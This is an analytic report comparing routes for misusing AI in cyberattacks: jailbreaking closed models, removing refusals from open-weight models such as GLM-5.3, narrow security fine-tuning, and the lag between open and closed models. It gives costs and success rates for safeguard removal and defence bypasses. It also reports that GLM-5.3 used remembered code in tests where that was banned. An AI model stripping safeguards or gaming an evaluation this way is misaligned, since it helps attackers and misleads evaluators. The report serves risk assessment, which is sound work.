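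Averages can also overstate how much ability an attacker loses, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. Some jailbreaks barely reduce the ability of the stronger Claude models, and someone who has one that still works has no reason to use a worse one. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when they argue that it is safe. This conclusion is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interests as a seller of closed models.

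A frontier model can lose some of its ability to a jailbreak and still be a better assistant than a weaker model at full ability. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than an unhindered Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions.

The invented figures used earlier to compare the routes gave the frontier model a 50% chance of completing a task and the stripped model 12%, but left out any ability the frontier model loses when jailbroken. A 7.7% loss would lower its chance to about 46%, and a 40% loss would lower it to 30%. To match the stripped model, the share of requests answered multiplied by the chance of avoiding a ban would then have to reach 0.26 or 0.40 respectively, instead of 0.24. The smaller loss barely changes the choice of route, while the larger one makes jailbreaking considerably harder to justify.

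### What a stripped model loses

Stripping mostly doesn't lower a model's scores on tests of general knowledge, though it changes the model itself and so could in principle do lasting damage. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports how six open-weight models scored on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, before and after the researchers suppressed refusals.

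| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | 66.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | 70.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | 65.2 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 71.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 76.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | 72.6 | −2.1 |

With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so none of these changes is clear evidence of a loss or gain in ability. But the exam is undemanding. The models had to answer with a letter immediately, without reasoning first, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a stripped model can complete a long task.

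Arithmetic is a more sensitive check, since a small disturbance early in a calculation can spread until the final answer is wrong. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) therefore tested stripped models on school mathematics problems. Young notes that earlier comparisons found large differences in ability between models stripped with different tools. Young's own experiments also showed that the quick measurement these tools use to limit damage did not reliably limit the loss of ability. Someone who downloads a stripped model may therefore not know how much ability it has lost.

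Removing refusals can harm a model's decisions as well as the accuracy of its answers. Young cites a study in which it made models more optimistic in their decisions, on a task that had never prompted a refusal. Users might not notice this in a chatbot, but an agent that is too confident that its last step worked could waste hours or alert a network's defenders. Nobody has shown that stripped models fail in this way during attacks.

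Vonk reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals and found no drop in its performance on science questions. This is the most relevant result for current attackers, because earlier evidence on removing safeguards came mainly from much smaller models. Science questions are still an indirect measure of the ability to write exploits, and comparing exploit scores before and after removal would be a direct test.

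Nikolić and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of jailbreaking and removing safeguards, because they tested both on the same model with the same questions. Retraining Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions it had been trained to refuse largely preserved its accuracy, while the loss from jailbreaks ranged from negligible to severe. Relative to the model's original ability, removing safeguards usually causes a smaller loss than an average jailbreak.

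An attacker cares about how much ability remains, and the two routes usually start from different models. If a jailbreak reduces a closed model's ability by 7.7% and stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model doesn't reduce its ability at all, the open-weight model produces better answers only if it began with more than about 92% of the closed model's ability. If the jailbreak reduced the closed model's ability by 40%, that threshold would fall to 60%.

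### Answering everything and answering well

People who share safety-stripped models tend to advertise the models' low refusal rates. Young warns against treating these rates as evidence of skill, writing that "compliance is also not competence". In one experiment that Young cites, removing refusals raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, stripped coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on model size.

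Such a model is still more dangerous than the original. The measure that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed, compliance multiplied by accuracy, would rise roughly fivefold in the security experiment, from about 0.05 to 0.24. Almost all of that increase comes from compliance, so someone who already had a compliant model of similar ability would gain very little.

The terrorism pilot also measured useful help separately from compliance. About 43% of responses were not outright refusals, but only around a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would find, so roughly a quarter of the non-refusals were of little use. In the pilot, 15% of responses opened with a warning or refusal and then supplied the full content anyway. A count of refusal phrases would have recorded many of these as safe.

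The accuracy a model loses when its safeguards are bypassed or removed protects less against cyberattacks than against some other kinds of misuse, except on long jobs where small errors build up. An intruder can usually tell at once that an exploit has failed, and can ask the model again. A flawed instruction for making a chemical might go unnoticed until much later, and an amateur would have trouble finding the mistake.

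### What each route costs

Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400, according to Vonk. The widely repeated figure of $1,200 comes from a footnote, in which Anthropic estimated that a team that had done the job before would need about 600 hours. Both figures work out to $2 an hour, so they appear to cover rented computing but not the wages of skilled staff.

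Removing safeguards from smaller models costs far less. Young describes methods that need only a single graphics processor. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests, on a budget of less than $200.

Developers can try to train models so that their refusals are harder to remove, but results so far are uneven. Young cites one method that limited the drop in refusals to at most 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 points in unprotected models. But in a separate test of defences on Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker who could try 96 variations succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% with no defence.

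Most attackers need not pay for removal, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release and are free to download. Running GLM-5.3, however, requires data-centre hardware. Saxe estimated that its predecessor needed eight high-end processors. At $2 an hour each, those would cost $16 an hour, so a little more than three days of continuous use would cost as much as the $1,200 removal.

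Users of a hosted model avoid that expense. Vonk reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known browser flaw into a working attack in an eight-hour session that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Renting eight processors for the same period would cost $128, although they could run a larger model and serve several people at once. A jailbroken hosted model is therefore likely to cost less money for occasional use.

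Jailbreaking also leads to failed attempts and lost accounts, which are harder to price. A safety-stripped model keeps working as it did when the attacker downloaded it, which suits a group that expects to use it for months.

*CyberLLMInstruct* found that security training weakened models' safeguards, sometimes severely. Every model fine-tuned on its 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses, which cover subjects such as malware analysis and simulated phishing, became less safe against every type of attack tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions to a model to override its intended behaviour, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

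That score measures resistance to manipulation, not the share of harmful requests the model would answer. It still suggests that training a model for attack work may weaken its safeguards at no extra cost. A company that trains a model for defenders may have to pay to restore them.

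## Whether narrow training adds attack skill

Security training can add skill, remove refusals or do both. To separate the two effects, researchers need three versions of the same model: the original, a copy without refusals, and a copy without refusals that has also had the security training.

gain from removing refusals = score without refusals − original score

gain from training = score with extra training − score without refusals

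Wallace and colleagues measured the two gains separately in their 2025 study of gpt-oss. Newer models have made their results outdated, but the method is still good.

### OpenAI's attempt to train an attacker

The researchers considered an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a finished model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They played this role themselves, applying OpenAI's most effective training methods to the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever succeeded.

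The researchers gave the model 264 capture-the-flag challenges for practice. In these puzzles, the solver finds hidden text by defeating deliberately weak software or encryption. The model had a command line, common security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions. The researchers saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps.

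The training barely helped. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Other methods, such as having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

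The two changes that had helped gpt-oss most in biology, removing refusals and adding web search, did not help with hacking. gpt-oss already did the cyber tests without refusing, and the trained model did not use its browser 74% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that most failed attempts had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred more puzzles did not fix these problems.

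OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology, where the retrained version was generally the most capable, often by a small margin. The other models had not received the same extra training, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but would not substantially advance what attackers could do.

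That conclusion quickly became dated. In August 2025, the researchers could say that every model they had evaluated fell well short of OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk. Since the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, it is no longer very reassuring that a new open-weight model trails o3.

The finding about training was also limited from the start. The researchers acknowledged that their practice set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that a better harness might have improved the model's performance. They showed only that one fairly narrow course of training added little to one well-trained model.

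### Four small specialists

Other groups have reported much larger gains from training smaller models. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes alias3-micro, a model with about 4 billion parameters from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a penetration-testing system built around a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Rigaki, Catania and Garcia published Hackphyr, a 7-billion-parameter agent, in 2024.

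| Model | Builder | Base model | What the test measured | Result | Closed models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias3-micro | Alias Robotics | Qwen3.5-4B | Action: 171 Cybench subtasks | 21.1%, against 7.6% for its base | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| xOffense | University of Information Technology, Ho Chi Minh City | Qwen3-32B | Action: 33 AutoPenBench tasks | 72.7%, against 30.3% for its base | GPT-4o |
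| CyberPal 2.0 | IBM | Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b | Knowledge and classification of threats | Ranked first and second at matching flaws to types of weakness | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Sec-Gemini v1 |
| Hackphyr | Rigaki, Catania and Garcia | A 7-billion-parameter model | Action in network-security environments | Comparable to much larger commercial models | Models available by 2024 |

Only alias3-micro was compared with a current frontier model, and it scored below that model's 29.2%. The other comparisons used closed models that were already out of date by late 2026.

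Alias Robotics trained alias3-micro by having it attempt security tasks and adjusting it towards the choices that a larger open model would have made at each point. Mayoral-Vilches puts the computing cost at $220 to $630. The test used a version of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, that splits 40 challenges into 171 smaller steps. A model gets one attempt at each step, with at most five actions, and then sees the correct answer before it moves on. The trained model solved 36 steps and the base model solved 13. The gap is too large to be chance, but the test gives more guidance than an intruder would have on a real network.

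The training may have weakened some of the model's other abilities. Alias Robotics asked both versions to extract seven facts from each of 447 invented security findings. The base model got all seven right for 47.0% of the findings, compared with 38.0% for the specialist. The specialist also followed more of the instructions hidden in the material it was reading (14 of 89, compared with 7 for the base), though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, defenders might find a specialised attack agent easier to mislead with planted text.

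xOffense learned from guides to more than 1,000 practice machines, the deliberately vulnerable computers on which security students train. Its test consisted of similar exercises plus 11 tasks based on real, published flaws. The fine-tuned model completed 24 of the 33 tasks, compared with 10 for its base and 7 for GPT-4o. Phung and colleagues say they kept the test tasks out of the training data. They credit part of the result to how xOffense coordinates several agents, so the comparison with the base says more about training than the one with GPT-4o does.

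Their results for the smaller steps within each task suggest what the training changed. The researchers ran everything five times.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Steps completed in at least one of five runs | Average completed per run |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 79.2% | 60.9% |

The base model was unreliable. Training extended the range of steps it could complete, but improved its consistency more. Given five tries, the base model would complete 52% of the steps, not far below the 61% that the trained model completed in one. An attacker trying to avoid detection on a live network might not get five tries, so consistency matters a lot to them.

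Other research also points to reliability as the main weakness. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes an experiment in which Happe and colleagues had general models attack a realistic corporate network. The models already knew enough about hacking to work without reference material, but their results varied from run to run. None of the studies the paper reviews used a security-tuned model. Developers usually kept such models private, and the published ones often could not operate tools.

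Specialised training may add security knowledge more easily than attack skill. Levi and colleagues trained CyberPal 2.0, a family of models for defenders who investigate threats, on a large set of worked security examples. The models beat their base models and other open models by 7% to 14% on average. The largest was built on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the model that OpenAI had failed to turn into a much better hacker. The two studies used different data and methods, so they don't show that knowledge is always easier to add. CyberPal's scores also don't measure attack skill, because its tests never required it to break into anything.

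Hackphyr's result is the hardest to interpret. According to You, Adavelly and colleagues, Hackphyr performed about as well as much larger commercial models. Their own experiment, described below, used real commands. They contrast this with testing in simulation, where an agent can avoid problems such as bad syntax and programs that wait for a reply.

### How badly a small model can do

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the lower end of attack skill. The University of Virginia team connected an 8-billion-parameter model to real security tools and had it attack a deliberately vulnerable practice machine in an isolated laboratory. Over three runs, it completed 6 of 55 tasks, or 10.9%.

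The model broke into the same two services on the machine in every run, which accounts for all six successes. In both cases the scan pointed to a single obvious action. The model failed wherever it had to work out the next step itself. It invented commands, chose tools that did not suit the service and mistook failures for progress. After learning that an approach had failed, it often tried it again in slightly different words.

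The model may have contributed little even to the successes. The surrounding software ranked the targets by a fixed rule before the model saw them, and You and colleagues acknowledge that a simple script following that ranking might have found the same two openings. The practice machine has also been used for teaching since 2010, so the model may have memorised guides to it.

The model is an imperfect baseline because the paper describes it in one place as having no task-specific training and in another as tuned for cybersecurity. Still, it failed on the same services each time, so more attempts would have achieved little. Small models like this one lack the ability to recover from mistakes, and the gap between the base and fine-tuned versions of xOffense suggests that training can supply some of that ability, at least in a larger model.

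### GLM-5.3 and the effect of broader training

The strongest evidence that extra training can add attack skill comes from a much larger model, GLM-5.3. According to Z.ai's model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text and code. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require a model to exploit known flaws, GLM-5.2 solved 29 (about 3%) and GLM-5.3 solved 105 (about 12%), according to Z.ai figures that noze reports. GLM-5.3 is still behind the best closed models. The figures are the company's own, but Anthropic's exploit tests support the same conclusion.

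This training was broad. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying it moved from coding exercises towards tasks "more like real units of expert work" in engineering and research. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* also describes practice on whole workflows. Z.ai says cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as this training expanded. Some of the practice involved security tasks, and it isn't possible to tell from the published scores how much each kind of practice contributed.

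Z.ai's account fits what OpenAI had found a year earlier. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from weak general agent skills, and training on hacking puzzles did little to correct them. Training on long, varied tasks, as Z.ai describes, teaches persistence more directly, and a model that learns persistence should improve at attacks along with everything else. On this reading, GLM-5.3 supports the view that general ability determines attack skill, even though its cyber gains came from extra training.

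The two projects differed in too many ways to show whether narrow training adds attack skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 753 billion parameters, with 40 billion active at a time, although published figures for its size vary. By that count it is about six times as large as the gpt-oss model that OpenAI retrained. It may also have received far more practice. Any of these differences could explain why one model improved so much and the other so little.

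Narrow training roughly doubled or tripled the small specialists' scores, but these models started from a lower level than gpt-oss and faced easier tests. A 4-billion-parameter model that often runs out of approaches to try can improve a lot with a few days of training, while a model that has already had months of general training may need more varied training to improve further. That would reconcile the results, but researchers would have to give the same training to models of several sizes to confirm it.

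Attackers can benefit from Z.ai's training without repeating it, because anyone can download a model once its developer publishes it. A criminal group that trains its own specialist therefore gains attack skill only if the result beats the best open-weight model it can run, not just the small model it started from.

Alias Robotics reports that its 30-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% on the same Cybench steps, nearly twice as much as alias3-micro. Its largest security model, with 800 billion parameters, solved 96 of the 171 steps, while Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model of similar size, solved 93. The large specialist model therefore had no clear advantage over the general-purpose one on this test.

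### Why specialists seem to beat frontier models

Some specialised models have nevertheless outscored well-known closed models. Alias Robotics' two larger models both beat Opus 5.5, and SuperIntel's defence model beat six frontier models at spotting flawed code. Security training may have made these models more skilled, but refusals, the harness or the choice of test could also explain the results.

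Refusals can also keep models out of comparisons. Dahiya and colleagues tried to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but their requests were repeatedly denied as a possible cybersecurity risk. Their conclusion that frontier models are not ready for security work therefore leaves out two of the most relevant models. It may still be a fair complaint from a defender who needs a working tool, but it is not evidence that those two models lack the skill.

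Opus 5.5's score on the Cybench steps raises a similar doubt. It solved 29.2% of them, while Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4%. Mayoral-Vilches says frontier models have stopped partway through authorised investigations, citing their usage policies, so refusals may account for some of the gap. The test also allowed Opus only five actions per step and no extended reasoning. Its run covered only 38 of the 40 challenges, but its score is a percentage of all 171 steps.

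An earlier test by the same company set much looser limits. Each model had three attempts at a whole challenge, with up to 300 interactions per attempt and a budget of $40 per challenge. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of 33 challenges and Alias Robotics' own alias3 solved 28. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the near tie under looser limits suggests that tight limits create part of the specialists' lead, and few attackers would limit themselves to five actions.

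If a specialised model outperforms a general one only because the general one refused, an attacker could get the same advantage by stripping the general model's safeguards. Specialised training also does not guarantee compliance. In a separate test, alias3-micro refused 81% of aggressive security prompts and 13% of harmless ones. On the hardest prompts, training had lowered the refusal rate only from 78% to 70%. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, by contrast, security training sometimes weakened safeguards severely. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training data, and someone who wants both skill and compliance may have to work on each separately.

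The software around a model (its harness) can matter as much as the model's training. The four main set-ups in Dahiya and colleagues' web tests all used Claude Code, so the differences between them came from the surrounding software.

| Set-up around Claude Code | Flaws found, out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 17 |
| Professional security tools added | 36 |
| Same tools, plus a structured testing method | 83 |
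| Structured method with fixed rules to confirm each finding | 68 |

These totals are sums of the paper's counts for each of the five applications. They are higher than the 4% to 8% (simple prompt) and 10% to 19% (with tools) in its summary. By these totals, the structured method found 2.3 times as many flaws, which is less than the fourfold improvement the paper claims. The 2.3-fold gain is still about as large as the one xOffense reported from fine-tuning, and it required no change to the model.

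The method may suit these applications especially well because SuperIntel's staff built them and also wrote a separate procedure for each family of flaw. The benefit could be smaller on unfamiliar software.

The underlying model still made a difference. With the same structured method, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws to Claude's 83, and it reported another 45 that did not exist. In longer runs it lost track of the task and began testing at random, which a good harness did not prevent. SuperIntel says its own attack model found a number comparable to Claude's and Gemini's, but those two totals were 35 apart, so the claim is imprecise. The attack model showed no clear lead over Claude when both used the same harness.

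Information about the target can matter just as much. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known bug. According to noze, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most, using the same harness throughout. When a company reports that training doubled a score, readers need to know whether both versions received the same tools, time and information.

Narrowly trained models have an advantage on narrow tests. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) fine-tuned small models to play a game about placing honeypots, which are decoy machines that lure intruders. The best of these models, with 7 billion parameters, was less than half as exploitable by an opponent as GPT-5 Mini. But GPT-5 Mini had no training on the game, and it is one of OpenAI's cheaper models. A small model can master a task with fixed rules and a few kinds of move, but an intrusion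 into an unfamiliar company is much less predictable.

SuperIntel's specialised defence model beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall at reading code because it raised only 7 false alarms to Sonnet's 31. It found fewer of the 78 flawed samples, 66 to Sonnet's 72. Fewer false alarms are valuable to a company with a long queue of warnings to check, but an attacker with time to test each lead might prefer the model that missed fewer flaws.

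Skill learned from recorded examples can also depend on a familiar environment. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites a study, covering 16 test environments, in which agents trained on recordings of earlier runs performed much worse after small changes to the interface. The study was not specific to hacking, but real networks differ from practice machines in far more than their interface. The specialised models' scores therefore probably overstate how well they would do against an unfamiliar target.

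The case for small specialised models is stronger on price and privacy than on ability. Alias Robotics ran forty agents at once on a single workstation graphics card, all using one copy of alias3-micro. Companies want to run models locally because it keeps confidential data on their own machines, and an attacker could value it for the same reason. The attacker would mainly gain what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, which means more attacks for the same money. Cheap agents that can exploit only the most obvious weaknesses could still break into badly maintained systems, but running more of them would not help against a network they can't breach.

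## How far the best downloadable models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model an attacker can download is less capable than the best closed one. The size of the gap depends on capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for cybersecurity in 2026 put this lag between four and seven months. These estimates often rely on tests with the closed model's outer protections switched off, so an attacker may get less out of the closed model than its score suggests.

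### How evaluators measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give many models the same tasks, find a closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight one, and count the months between their release dates. AISI uses this method. The result depends on the tasks, since an open-weight model can match a recent closed model on short puzzles but only an older one on long attacks.

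CAISI first combines several tests into one measure. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model completes the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty completes it half the time. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points below that level would complete the same task about 9% of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's cyber ability, which is a strong assumption if models are good at different things.

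The research group Epoch AI has a similar index, the Cyber ECI, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models construct exploits. Lyptus Research instead estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a person would need. Lyptus used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag is therefore about one doubling, which implies that when the best closed models could handle three-hour tasks, open ones could handle tasks of about an hour and a half.

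Measuring open models' lag in months can overstate it. *How far behind are open models?* explains that scores vary by chance, so the first model to reach a given level has often had a lucky result. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed models more chances at an early lucky result.

The lag can also be measured only after an open-weight model catches up. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that figure when o1-preview came out in September 2024. Likewise, nobody can tell from a lag measured today how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones.

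### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as cryptography and web exploitation. They ranged from problems that a data analyst might solve to eight that normally call for more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

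The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the strongest models even at release.

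AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The difference would matter to an attacker because a skilled person could help a model past one hard step, but a model that cannot sustain a plan needs constant supervision.

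AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these results. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. However, GLM-5.2 matched only models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

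CAISI's scores from the same month show how large a difference in ability a lag of a few months can mean. The first test below, ExploitBench, measures exploit writing. The second is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | Capture-the-flag challenges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

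CAISI also found signs that public benchmarks can overstate how well open-weight models perform. GLM-5.2 scored 12 percentage points below Opus 4.8 on a well-known public programming test, and 19 points below it on one that CAISI wrote and kept private. The wider gap is only a hint, because the two tests measure different skills, but a model cannot have seen the answers to a private test during training.

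### Kimi K3

In late July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to publish the model's weights. In a preliminary assessment, they found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 points, depending on how powerful its exploit is. A crash earns a little, and the top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose. The overall score is the share of all available points, so a model can score respectably without completing a single attack.

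Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment, but it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models did so on an average of 20. For an attacker who needs a working exploit, K3 would have been much further behind the closed models than its overall score suggests.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even so, an open-weight model could now sometimes complete a full simulated intrusion, which only a few closed models had done before.

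### GLM-5.3

In August, GLM-5.3 became the next open-weight model to take the lead. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on that benchmark. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of both on CyberGym, which does not require powerful exploits.

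On 17 September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as around four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic reported (Fasano et al.) that GLM-5.3 produced a complete, working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

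The 12% Anthropic measured counts only complete attacks, while Z.ai's 54.4% includes partial progress, so the two figures are compatible. Rates of complete attacks also vary between evaluators. As of July, the leading US models had achieved full code execution on about half of ExploitBench's tasks, while Anthropic measured 14% for Mythos Preview. The models, the number of attempts or the test conditions may have differed, so the safest comparisons are between models that the same evaluator tested in the same way.

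Japan's AI Safety Institute published both kinds of figure on 30 October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The institute gave each model one attempt at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the third level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 (52.1%) | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 (32.6%) | 1 | 19 |
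| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 (21.0%) | 0 | 5 |

GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution on seven of its eight best tasks. Its score is close to the 8.70 points that Z.ai reported, which makes Z.ai's figure more credible. CAISI reported a higher score, about 9.8 points, but it kept the best of three attempts at each task.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a larger gap on longer attacks. It gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover from failed approaches. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

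In other tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that can reproduce the original code can compare it with the altered version to see what changed. Those tests allowed this, but GLM-5.3 also did it repeatedly in another set of tests where Irregular had explicitly banned it.

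This casts doubt on scores for finding planted flaws more than on the three completed attacks, which came from a different test. Using remembered code would also help less against real software, because the version the model remembers usually contains the flaw too. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so the problem is not limited to open ones.

ExploitBench has a related weakness because the software flaws it tests are public. The Japanese institute warns that a model may have learned from published analyses, fixes or exploits during training. An open-weight model that matches an older closed one may have been trained on more recent data, which could make the lag look shorter than it is.

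### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier by six to seven months, a longer lag than CAISI's estimate (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

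| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tasks | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity tests | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Benchmarks in the Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement over how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models seems to come from the end date used. Epoch AI's newsletter counts back from late October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. The model falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which put it four to five months behind at release, close to CAISI's figure.

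The lag at release measures how quickly open-weight developers reach a level of ability. Someone choosing a tool in October would care more about the current gap, which grows every month until a better open-weight model appears. By October, the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had scores of 171.

The lag also depends on the type of task. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 had no measurable lag behind the closed models in Z.ai's comparison. AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on a long attack. Irregular's scenarios suggest an even longer lag, because Irregular had first seen a similar pattern of progress with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The evidence for the longest tasks is thin, but it fits Lambert's argument that closed models work more reliably as agents.

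Across all subjects, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, about the same as the shorter estimates for cybersecurity. These figures do not clearly support Lambert's other suggestion, that open models might catch up on cyber skills before they catch up in general.

The question about the future that AISI left open in July now has a partial answer. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so open-weight models might have needed close to a year to match it. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it within five months in Anthropic's exploit test, but no open-weight model had caught up on the broader Cyber ECI by late October.

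### Testing closed models without their protections

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. The US models in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 also had theirs off. This makes sense for measuring ability, because a classifier that interrupted a task would make the model look less skilled than it is. But attackers who open an ordinary account get the public versions, which have those safeguards on.

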